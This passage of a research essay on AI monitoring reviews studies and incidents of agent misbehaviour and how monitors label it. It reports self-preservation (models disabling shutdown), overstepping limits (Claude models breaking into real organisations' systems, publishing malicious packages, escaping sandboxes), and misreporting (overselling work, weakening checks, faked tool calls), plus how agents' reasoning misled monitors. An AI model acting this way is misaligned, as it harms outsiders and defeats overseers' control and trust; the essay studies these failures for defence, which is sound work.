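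Asking for a category may not have caused the change, because the longer prompt added several requirements at once. Adding only labeled examples, without asking for a category, moved GPT-4o-mini's error rates in the same direction, to 18% misses and 48% false alarms. Yang and colleagues conclude that changes to the prompt mostly trade one kind of error for the other. They did not check whether the monitors' categories were correct. A cleaner experiment would vary only the category field in the prompt.

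Given either experiment's results, a developer can simply ask for the verdict in one request and, if the monitor flags the run, ask for the category in a second. Asking for the category then can't improve or worsen detection, and it adds little computation because only flagged runs need the second request.

### Some kinds are easier to detect than others

The right label is no help if the monitor never flags the run. AutoMonitor-Bench has three types of misbehavior, and across the 22 models that Yang and colleagues tested, detection varied a lot between them:

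- **Safety and permission violations**, such as helping with a harmful request or writing insecure code, were the easiest to catch.
- **Sycophancy and bias**, here meaning that a model abandons a correct answer because of a misleading hint, produced many misses and few false alarms.
- **Specification gaming**, the closest of the three to reward hacking, fell in between, with large differences from one monitor to another.

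With the verdict-only prompt, the four monitors in the table above wrongly flagged 47% to 65% of the harmless cases in the specification gaming set, but only 14% to 25% of those in the sycophancy set. One overall error rate conceals this. (The cases are answers to questions, code and worked reasoning rather than long agent runs, so the exact rates may not carry over.)

Training a monitor on familiar categories can make it worse at detecting others. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on safety violations in code. Its miss rate on that type fell from 59% to zero, but it then missed 86% of the specification gaming in code. Even after training on the full dataset, the model missed 70% of a kind of specification gaming that was absent from its training data, compared with 49% before fine-tuning. A developer who trains a monitor to recognize a fixed list of categories should therefore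 also test it on misbehavior outside the list, because it may have become worse at detecting new cases even if it labels known ones very accurately.

### Labels on real coding sessions

Synthetic tests can't establish how well labels work in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and kept the 16,118 in which the developer objected in the conversation. GPT-5.4 then labeled each episode. Two researchers independently labeled a random sample of 100, then resolved their disagreements to produce reference labels.

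| Question | The two researchers agreed | GPT-5.4 matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| What form did the problem take? | 79% | 84% |
| What caused it? | 65% | 72% |
| How severe was the damage? | 71% | 64% |
| Where was the damage? | 76% | 86% |
| Did anyone resolve it? | 92% | 96% |
| Who resolved it? | 85% | 88% |

Exact agreement averages 78% for the researchers and 82% for GPT-5.4. These rates are not corrected for chance, which inflates some of the rows. GPT-5.4 marked about 91% of all episodes as having no visible resolution, so a judge that always gave this answer would probably score about 90% on that question.

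Still, the same model that found the right failure mode in 13.5% of ATBench runs matched the experts on the form of the problem in 84% of these episodes. One reason is that the list was shorter, with seven main forms and a catch-all. Tang and colleagues also revised their categories over three rounds, reading samples of GPT-5.4's own provisional labels to find categories to split, merge or redefine. And the developers' complaints often revealed what had gone wrong, which is information that a monitor doesn't have when it watches agents working alone. In one session, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took this as a request and changed the format, and the developer replied that the whole presentation should be in landscape. That reply makes it fairly easy to see that the agent misread a question and did more than the developer wanted.

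The researchers found cause the hardest question, and GPT-5.4's answers to it were unstable. When Tang and colleagues asked the model each question in a separate prompt, it gave the same cause as before in only 61% of 500 episodes. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with GPT-5.4 on the cause 60% of the time. GPT-5.4 also answered "cannot determine" for 27% of all episodes, and for 48% of those in which the agent had misreported its own work. Tang and colleagues attribute such gaps to information missing from the logs, such as the state of the project.

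The severity labels deserve even more suspicion. GPT-5.4 judged that in 90.5% of all episodes the developer lost only effort or trust and no system was damaged. But it matched the reference on severity in only 64 of the 100 sampled episodes. If the sample resembles the whole, about 90 of the 100 had the "effort or trust" label. Even if the other ten labels were all wrong, they would account for only ten of the 36 mismatches, so at least 26 of the 90 must be wrong too. The finding that nine in ten episodes do no damage therefore relies on GPT-5.4's least accurate judgment. Tang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 drew the line between lost effort and minor damage differently, but that both models rarely found damage that was hard to reverse.

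Categories of false alarm did improve detection in this study. GPT-5.4 flagged 29,896 suspected episodes in a first pass. In a second pass, it checked each one against its evidence, using definitions of eight ways a claim could be invalid. For example, the agent might have done the work outside the visible log, or the developer might never have objected. The second pass removed almost half of the episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the rest to be genuine. When Tang and colleagues deleted the eight definitions from the prompt, the share of episodes that passed rose from 56% to 74%. They read 30 of the additional episodes that passed, and 27 were false positives. A monitor may benefit more from a list of ways a flag can be wrong than from a list of kinds of misbehavior.

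Another design gives each behavior its own judge, so a session can receive both labels, one or neither. Researchers used it on 8,600 real coding sessions to look for overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, where an agent weakens a check on its work without permission. Each judge answered yes or no and could mark the decision as a close call. While refining the instructions, the researchers also had a second model argue against every case a judge had called severe. They found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

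Those percentages are rates of flagging, and the study does not establish how often the flags were right. Nearly half of the severe monitor evasion came from one user, perhaps because that user's sessions contained explicit rules about code review. An agent can evade a review only if someone required it, so the count depends partly on how many rules users write down. Separate judges also take more work as the list of categories grows, since each needs its own instructions and has to read the whole session.

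### Finding the step that went wrong

A monitor can name the correct category without finding the right evidence. ATBench labels whole trajectories but not individual steps. In the WhatsApp case described earlier, the official risk source is the hidden command that the agent at first declined to follow. A monitor could name the risk source correctly by spotting that command, without noticing the later step at which the agent failed.

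Tang and colleagues mention MAST, other researchers' scheme of 14 failure modes drawn from 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. They also mention later work that tries to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. Knowing the step would often help a reviewer more than knowing the category, because the reviewer would know where in a long record to start reading.

*AgentDoG* includes a method for this. It takes the agent's final action and measures how much each earlier step increased the probability of that action. If $T_{\le i}$ is the record up to step $i$ and $a$ is the final action, the score for step $i$ is

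$$\Delta_i = \log P(a \mid T_{\le i}) - \log P(a \mid T_{\le i-1})$$

A large positive score means that adding step $i$ to the record made the action much more likely. For each sentence in the highest-scoring steps, the method then measures how far the action's probability falls when the sentence is removed, and how probable the action is given that sentence alone.

In one example, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei, but the contact list has three people with that name. The agent guesses that the user means a coworker and sends the money. The method picks out the sentence containing that guess when it uses AgentDoG's probabilities, but it picks out the later message confirming the payment when it uses probabilities from the model that the laboratory trained to make AgentDoG.

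The evidence for the method is three such examples, with no accuracy rate. The probabilities also come from the monitor's model, which may not be the model that acted. A high score therefore identifies text that would have made *the monitor* more likely to take the action, and the agent may have acted for a different reason.

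## Can a monitor tell an honest error from deliberate misbehavior?

In the earlier example, an agent was told to delete old test files and deleted a live folder with a similar name. The log shows a command, a path and a confirmation. A careless agent would leave the same log as one that wanted the folder gone and used the similar names as an excuse. If the agent had first written that nobody would question a mix-up, a reader could easily tell that the deletion was deliberate. Without that sentence, the reader couldn't tell, even if the agent had the same reasons.

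Intention therefore depends on what the agent believed and what it would have done if the facts had been different, as well as on the trajectory. Two models can give the same wrong answer, word for word, on a test of dangerous skills, with one failing honestly because it lacks the skill and the other deliberately underperforming despite having it.

Labels of intent are hard to test as well as hard to assign. To test a monitor for exfiltration, staff can run an attack in a simulation and check whether the data left, but they can't check whether the agent meant to send it. They have to rely on people's readings of the transcript, which are least certain in the cases where the monitor is most likely to fail. A tester who wants to fool the monitor starts by removing the sentences that made the intent obvious, and then people can't classify the transcript either.

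### Clues in the record

The most direct clue is visible reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a task before acting. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers could read this text for "the intent to misbehave", but warned that the opportunity might not last. A model can also leave out the consideration that led to its action, or write a justification that had little to do with what it did.

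Concealment is another clue. An agent that deletes logs or lies about its work seems to expect an objection, which an agent making an innocent mistake would not. Openness is weaker evidence of innocence, since an agent that doesn't care about objections has no reason to hide either. It also matters whom the agent deceives. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press that person into accepting it. A hacking exercise might require deceiving the target, so this deception alone does not show that the model was hiding anything from the testers.

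If an agent carries on after a correction, a misunderstanding becomes less plausible. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed their incident in a simulation, after adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary that served as the model's memory of its earlier work. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. But corrections quickly become less effective. Anthropic replayed a different incident with a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent that repeats the behavior may therefore be defying the instruction, or its own recent activity may have weakened the instruction's effect.

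Investigators can also ask who benefits from an act. If an agent writing a sales report copied its own weights, that would look worse than borrowing a password to finish the report, because the copying would do nothing for the report. But many acts serve both the task and the agent. Extra access helps an agent complete its work and gives it more power, and staying switched on preserves the agent and lets it finish what it was doing.

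### Changing one condition

A small study did establish the cause of apparent self-preservation in some AI models. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, had built an environment in which a model works on a simple task and learns that its machine may be shut down before it finishes. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism. The log alone doesn't show whether they were trying to preserve themselves or were confused about which instruction took priority.

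*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown. The model's reasoning suggested a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The researchers then changed the prompt to say explicitly that complying with shutdown took priority over the task. A model trying to preserve itself should have kept resisting, but the resistance vanished, as expected if the model had ranked its instructions wrongly.

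The hypothesis came from the model's reasoning but was tested by changing the prompt, so the conclusion did not rest on the model's account of itself. The experiment rules out only a drive to avoid shutdown that is strong enough to override a clear order in this environment. A model could still work out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, and resist when its instructions leave room but obey a clear order. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the model would resist shutdown for some other goal, such as one it acquired in training.

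The result also doesn't hold for every model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's own study, covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Resistance varied with the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing rules. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models kept resisting even when the prompt gave shutdown priority over everything else. Palisade's researchers still agree that the main cause is probably a drive to complete tasks rather than a wish to survive.

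A monitor that saw only one of Gemini's original runs could have accurately reported that the agent disabled its off switch, but it would have needed the second set of runs to determine why.

### Four break-ins during security tests

Reruns gave a less clear answer in a set of real incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. In September it published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

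Every test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The prompts also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

| Model | What it did | What it said about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software; 15 outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
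| Internal research model | Lost its assigned target when the machine shut down on schedule, then attacked neighboring systems and got into one | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its user data and deleted an account | Real, but included in the exercise |
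| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke its own target by accident, tried eight times to give up, then entered an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic came close to calling all this an honest error. It described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September, the company withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

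The evidence that a model can recognize signs of a real system, yet explain them away or ignore them during a task, is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic took the tool results that the model had seen during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. When security companies' scanners installed its package, for instance, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

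Anthropic also paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, it answered that they might up to about 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, that figure was near zero, although nothing it had learned in between justified the change.

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at roughly 45%. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have made it less frequent. When one added line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route,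 though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Mythos 5 was therefore not indifferent to harming outsiders, but it stopped only when it was certain the target was real, and strong evidence should have been enough.

An edit adding a record that the business had existed for years made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which already described the company as real and still interacted with the company's system in about two-thirds of runs. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than changing anything, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. When asked whether it had authorization, the model said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that nobody had. This is the closest of the incidents to an honest error, since the model was apparently wrong about its permission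 and mostly stopped when it learned better, although it had hardly ever checked whether it had permission.

Luck may explain why the research model appeared to behave best. It stopped on its own after recognizing a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. In another rerun, the model had an approved way to abandon a broken task without penalty, and it used it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Much of the trouble apparently came from giving the model an impossible task and no approved way to abandon it.

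Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned because it showed *biased reasoning*, meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. However, when Anthropic told Mythos 5 that nobody would read its answer, the model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers instead of 13%. The company considers the effect small, but it suggests that the model was somewhat less frank with people than it could have been.

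The models' conduct was closer to recklessness than to "honest error" or "sabotage." People who judge human conduct have long needed this category between accident and purpose. Mythos 5 had most of the facts, so its conduct was more than a mistake. But the models weren't trying to damage anything they had been trusted with. They harmed strangers while working on what they had been asked to do. A monitor with only the labels "honest error" and "sabotage" would have to either excuse the models or accuse them of something they did not do.

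Anthropic was assessing its own products, and some of its evidence is weak. AI graders classified most of the model outputs, and the replays started from transcripts in which the model was already misbehaving, which may have made it more likely to continue. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Their output suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the tools can produce false descriptions.

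There is some outside support, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the separate AISI incident was part of a test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident while adding facts to the model's memory, each suggesting that the person under attack was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With about four such facts, Mythos 5 said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but even with sixteen it did not stop in any run. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between what models said and did depended on the wording of the question, and with a simpler question the gap was clear in only three models. Still, a monitor that asks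 an agent what it intended may get a sensible answer that does not predict what the agent will do next.

### How dependable is visible reasoning?

The reasoning that Mythos 5 wrote during its incident would also have misled a monitor. When Anthropic ran part of its offline monitoring pipeline on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's claims that it was in a simulation led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

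Hiding the reasoning from monitors would not be a general solution. In the research model's incident, the actions and tool results alone did not trigger a flag, and the monitor raised one only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it.

Visible reasoning is also becoming less dependable in general. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over what their reasoning showed as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The institute's technical report,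 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

Models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Those tests measured whether models can omit content on instruction, and how often they do it unasked is unknown.

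For labels of intent, the main effect is on transcripts that look innocent. Call a transcript *clean* if its reasoning contains no sign of bad intent. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a harmful act was deliberate:

$$\frac{P(\text{deliberate}\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{error}\mid\text{clean})}=\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{error})}\times\frac{P(\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{error})}$$

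Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of harmful acts are deliberate and that agents making honest errors always leave clean transcripts, with no sign of intent. A clean transcript then lowers the probability of intent from 50% to about 17% if deliberate agents reveal their intent 80% of the time, but only to about 41% if they reveal it 30% of the time. In the second case, a monitor that still treats a clean transcript as strong evidence of innocence will excuse too many agents, even if it reads every word correctly.

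An explicit plan to do harm is still strong evidence of deliberate misbehavior, unless the agent was doing an exercise that asked for one. Visible reasoning is therefore more reliable for raising a monitor's suspicion than for dismissing it.

### Who should judge intent?

One answer is that monitors should label only what they can observe and leave intent to investigators. A reviewer can check labels such as "published a package on a public site" and "used credentials that nobody gave it" against the log, and they stay true whatever the agent believed. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise people who test models to treat undesired behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model says that it is in a simulation. The results from the four incidents also favor this approach. Anthropic's monitors for attempts to leave a sandbox caught the behavior reliably, while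 the monitor that could be persuaded that the activity was permitted missed the worst case.

Investigators also have better tools than monitors do. They can replay a run with one fact changed, question copies of the model and spend weeks comparing the results. Yet Anthropic's staff misjudged the cause in July, even with full access to the transcripts. A monitor reading one transcript for the first time is unlikely to do better.

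The opposing argument is that the response often can't wait for an investigation. If the agent misread an instruction, its operator can clarify the instruction and restart the agent. If it acted deliberately, restarting it could be dangerous, and someone should check its other work. Whoever makes that decision will judge the agent's intent, probably in a hurry, even if the monitor doesn't. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies separately among the things monitoring should detect, and it is hard to tell a mistake from a strategy without some judgment about intent. Leaving that judgment to investigators also assumes they will get to the case, but most flagged cases will never receive weeks of attention. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) considers how the ability to investigate incidents could deteriorate.

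On present evidence, the case for labeling conduct is stronger, because a monitor's guess about intent can depend heavily on what the agent says about itself. But the two sides would disagree less if the monitor reported evidence of intent without naming the intent. It could record what the agent said it believed, what in the log contradicted that, whether anyone had corrected the agent, and whether it hid anything and from whom. The monitor could also judge each run twice, with and without the agent's visible reasoning. A gap like the one between 1% and 50% would show that the monitor excused the agent mainly because of the agent's own account.

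If a developer wants a provisional judgment, the monitor could phrase it as a prediction that a rerun can test. "A notice that access was forbidden would have stopped this" turned out to be largely true of Opus 4.7, while "Signs that the target was real would have stopped this" turned out to be false of Mythos 5. In the GitHub run, an agent broke out of its sandbox to publish results it had been told to post only on Slack. The obvious prediction is that it would have stayed on Slack if its prompt had said which of the two conflicting instructions took priority. If the agent stayed on Slack in a rerun with that change, the conflict would explain the publication. If it still spent an hour looking for a hole in the sandbox, the conflict would not be enough to explain what it did.

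## When does the category change what responders do?

In the GitHub case, some steps don't depend on which category the monitor assigned. Whether the agent misread its instructions or ignored them, it makes sense to pause the agent and take down the pull request, and the hole in the sandbox needs closing, which responders can do without waiting for a rerun of the case.

Categories help responders more than a bare alarm does only if at least two of them call for different actions. Whether they do can change during an incident, because responders have to contain the harm, investigate what happened, repair the damage and whatever allowed it, and report the incident to people outside the team, which the law sometimes requires. A label may therefore determine what somebody does a week later even if it made no difference in the first ten minutes.

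### Four causes and one response

Claude Code's auto mode is the best counterexample to the idea that responders need categories. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Auto mode passes the decision to a classifier, an AI model that judges each action before it runs.

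Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Overeager behavior.** The agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find.
- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges what its action will affect. It may think that a shared resource exists only for testing.
- **Prompt injection.** Instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page redirect the agent.
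- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

Auto mode blocks the action in all four cases, and its classifier doesn't try to determine which one applies. It would have little evidence for doing so, because Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's commands. If an agent sends a file of passwords to an outside address, the command is the same whether a web page told it to or it decided to on its own. Removing the explanations also keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, which is roughly what happened when Mythos 5's claims about a simulation misled Anthropic's offline monitor.

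Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later. Other actions go through up to two stages. In the fast stage, the classifier is told to lean toward blocking and gives a one-word answer. The slower stage runs only if that answer is to block, which saves compute. It rereads the same material, reasons about it step by step, and can overrule the fast stage.

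| Test set | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some actions that the fast stage had rightly stopped. It raises the number of missed overeager actions from three or four to about nine out of 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the slower stage is plausibly between 9% and 30%.

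Better labels would not have prevented most of those misses, because none of the four causes indicates whether the user consented to an action. In the majority of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous act but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For example, it detected a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as consent.

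A single response can work for every category partly because wrongly blocking an action does little harm. The agent receives the refusal and the reason for it, and usually finds another way to do the task. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, for whatever reasons, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

### Exceptions inside auto mode

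Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer results. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked auto mode with synthetic misbehavior. Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier in response, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

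Neither result replaces Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the testers' commands were plainly dangerous and Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious. The 52 overeager actions are harder to recognize because they came from agents that were trying to be useful. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, reports a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's, particularly because the classifier never checks some file edits.

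The August version also makes auto mode a weaker counterexample, because one category changes who can authorize an action and how. A user can normally approve an action that the classifier would otherwise block. But Anthropic now puts data exfiltration under a "hard deny" rule, so the classifier should never approve it, whatever the user has said. A user who still wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

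The rule also means the classifier no longer has to judge consent in these cases, which is its main weakness. It still has to recognize exfiltration, and the command alone may not be enough. Pushing code to a public repository could leak it, for example, even if pushing it to the team's private repository is routine. Anthropic now has the classifier check whether the destination is public, private or trusted. In one case inside the company, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

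Planted instructions, one of the four causes, also get their own response. Before the agent reads a web page, file or tool result, a separate probe scans it for planted instructions and warns the agent to be suspicious of the content if it finds any. That warning would not help with an overeager agent, which has no planted instructions to distrust. So even in a system built around one response, Anthropic distinguishes categories where it has a different response to offer.

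### What a correct label is worth

Suppose a monitor flags a run in which an agent may have leaked a database password. Replacing the password causes disruption that costs $k$. Leaving a leaked password in place costs a larger amount, $L$, and the probability that the password really leaked is $p$. Without any further information, the responder can replace the password in every such case, at a cost of $k$ each time, or in none, at an average cost of $pL$. With a perfectly accurate label, the responder replaces it only after a real leak, at an average cost of $pk$. The label is therefore worth

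$$V = \min(k,\; pL) - pk$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a password has leaked, a leak would cost \$5,000 if nobody acted, and replacing the password costs \$100. Without a label, the responder should replace it every time, since the expected loss from doing nothing is \$1,000. A label that identifies leaks lets the responder replace the password only when needed, which cuts the average cost from \$100 to \$20 and makes the label worth \$80 per case. If a dozen services depend on the password and replacing it costs \$800, the label is worth \$640. If replacing it were free, the label would be worth nothing, because the responder would replace the password every time.

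Blocking one command in auto mode disrupts almost nothing, so a label adds little. Halting a week-long training run, or withdrawing a model from everyone who works with it, is far more disruptive, so it helps to know what kind of problem it is first. A label also adds little if the responder is already nearly sure of the category. Real monitors make mistakes, so their labels are worth less than these figures and can do harm if responders trust them too much.

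### Responses to the four example categories

The table below lists what a team might do after confirming each of the four example categories. It is an illustration and does not describe any company's procedure.

| | Sabotage | Exfiltration | Reward hacking | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preserve** | Every version of the files that the agent changed; its reasoning | Network logs; a copy of what left and where it went | The scoring code, test results and submitted work | The instructions, file names and tool results the agent had in front of it |
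| **Call** | The security team, the owner of the damaged system and whoever is responsible for the model's alignment | The security team, the owner of the data and the operator of the receiving server | The team that wrote the task or its tests | The person who gave the instruction and the owner of the affected system |
| **Revoke** | Write access for this agent, and perhaps for others that run the same model | The leaked credentials, then the agent's outside access | Usually no access, but approval of the result | Access to the affected resource until someone clarifies the instruction |
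| **Recheck** | All work by this agent, and perhaps by the same model elsewhere | Earlier transfers, and every use of the credentials since the leak | Other results that the same tests approved | Other runs with the same instructions or confusing names |
| **Repair** | Restore a trusted version; withdraw or retrain the model if the behavior recurs | Replace credentials; get outside copies deleted where possible | Fix the tests, rerun the task and keep the bad run out of training data | Restore what was lost; fix the instruction, name or permission |

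During containment, exfiltration differs most from the other categories because the harm can continue after the agent stops. In the sales-report example, halting the agent would leave the uploaded script and the colleague's password on the outside server. Someone has to change the password quickly, whether the agent uploaded it carelessly or for its own purposes.

A responder doesn't strictly need the word "exfiltration" to know what to do. "A working password is on an outside server" is a better description and leads directly to the right action. The label is shorthand for such facts and is most useful to people who haven't read the case yet, such as a coordinator deciding whether to wake the security team or leave a message for the person who wrote the tests.

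The investigation has to begin before anyone is sure of the category, because evidence can disappear. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, warns that information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of it. The first row of the table is therefore a poor guide to what a team should save in the first hour. If the team treats a deleted folder as an honest error and saves only the instructions, it may lose the file history showing that the agent also deleted the backups. It is safer to save the whole trajectory, the changed files and the network logs in every confirmed case, and to use the category to decide where to look first.

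The category also affects how widely the team should search. If a confusing folder name caused the deletion, the team can check other runs that used the same folders. If the agent deleted the folder deliberately, the team has reason to search the work of every agent running that model. The second search can take far more effort, and a misleading folder name would hardly justify one as wide as Anthropic's after the four break-ins.

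To fix misbehavior, responders need to know why an agent did something more than what it did. In the shutdown experiments, a clearer prompt stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from disabling its off switch, but it did not stop some of OpenAI's models. A team that knew only what the agent had done could not tell whether to rewrite the prompt or change the model. Similarly, if an agent reward hacks because a test is weak, replacing the agent achieves little, because the next one can exploit the same weakness.

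The same principle can show that a list is missing a category. In Anthropic's reruns of the break-ins, a firm note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7, but strong evidence that the internet was real did not stop Mythos 5. A model like Mythos 5 needs limits that hold regardless of its reasoning, such as a sandbox with no connection to the internet. "Honest error" and "reckless" should be separate labels if the first leads to clearer instructions and the second to enforced limits. The distinction matters less if a company would enforce the limits anyway.

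### Acting before the diagnosis

Nuclear power plants once based their first response to an accident on a diagnosis, but the industry changed this after a serious accident began at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. The President's Commission found that mechanical malfunctions started the accident and human errors made it much worse. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but the operators believed the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

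Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that before the accident, procedures required workers to diagnose the cause of a problem to find out which steps to follow. Even a correct diagnosis helped little if the equipment named in the procedure was broken or unavailable. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), designers had analyzed a list of single events that could start an accident, and the procedures covered that list. An operator facing two faults at once, or an unlisted event, might find that no procedure fitted.

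The newer procedures begin with symptoms, such as temperature, pressure and water level, and with a few safety functions that operators must maintain whatever has happened. These include controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core and containing radioactive material. If the core is losing its cooling, operators work on restoring it and can look for the leak afterwards. According to the IAEA, good procedures let operators start the right response without spending time on a diagnosis, and keep them focused on the most important information when many alarms sound at once.

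A team responding to an AI agent could write a similar list: the agent can take no further actions, no leaked credential still works, nothing the agent changed can reach users until someone has checked it, and the evidence is safe. A responder can verify all of these without knowing why the agent acted.

Nuclear engineers still saw a use for diagnosis. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report from the period after the accident, accepts that procedures based on symptoms could work well in theory, but raises the concern that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, so operators might reach an ambiguous diagnosis and respond ineffectively. The designers of Point Lepreau, a Canadian plant, kept both approaches. *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, explains that operators who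 recognize the cause of a problem follow a specific procedure for it, if there is one. For other serious problems, they follow a separate track based on critical safety measurements.

That arrangement would suit monitors that give a diagnosis. When the category is clear and the team has prepared a response to it, responders can use that response. When the monitor reports "unknown" or the label looks doubtful, they can fall back on the general list. A wrong or missing category then delays them somewhat, but they still have a plan.

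The comparison is limited because an agent, unlike a reactor, might try to mislead its operators. For example, OpenAI's agents faked their tool calls during the Hugging Face break-in. A response based on symptoms depends on an accurate record of them.

Some misbehavior also has no symptom that a gauge could show. If an agent quietly weakens a safety test, every system may keep running normally for months. Engineers know a reactor's fairly small number of safety functions from its design, but an agent with access to code, email and payments can cause harm in ways that nobody has listed. Covert sabotage may be discovered only because a person or a monitor checked for that kind of act.

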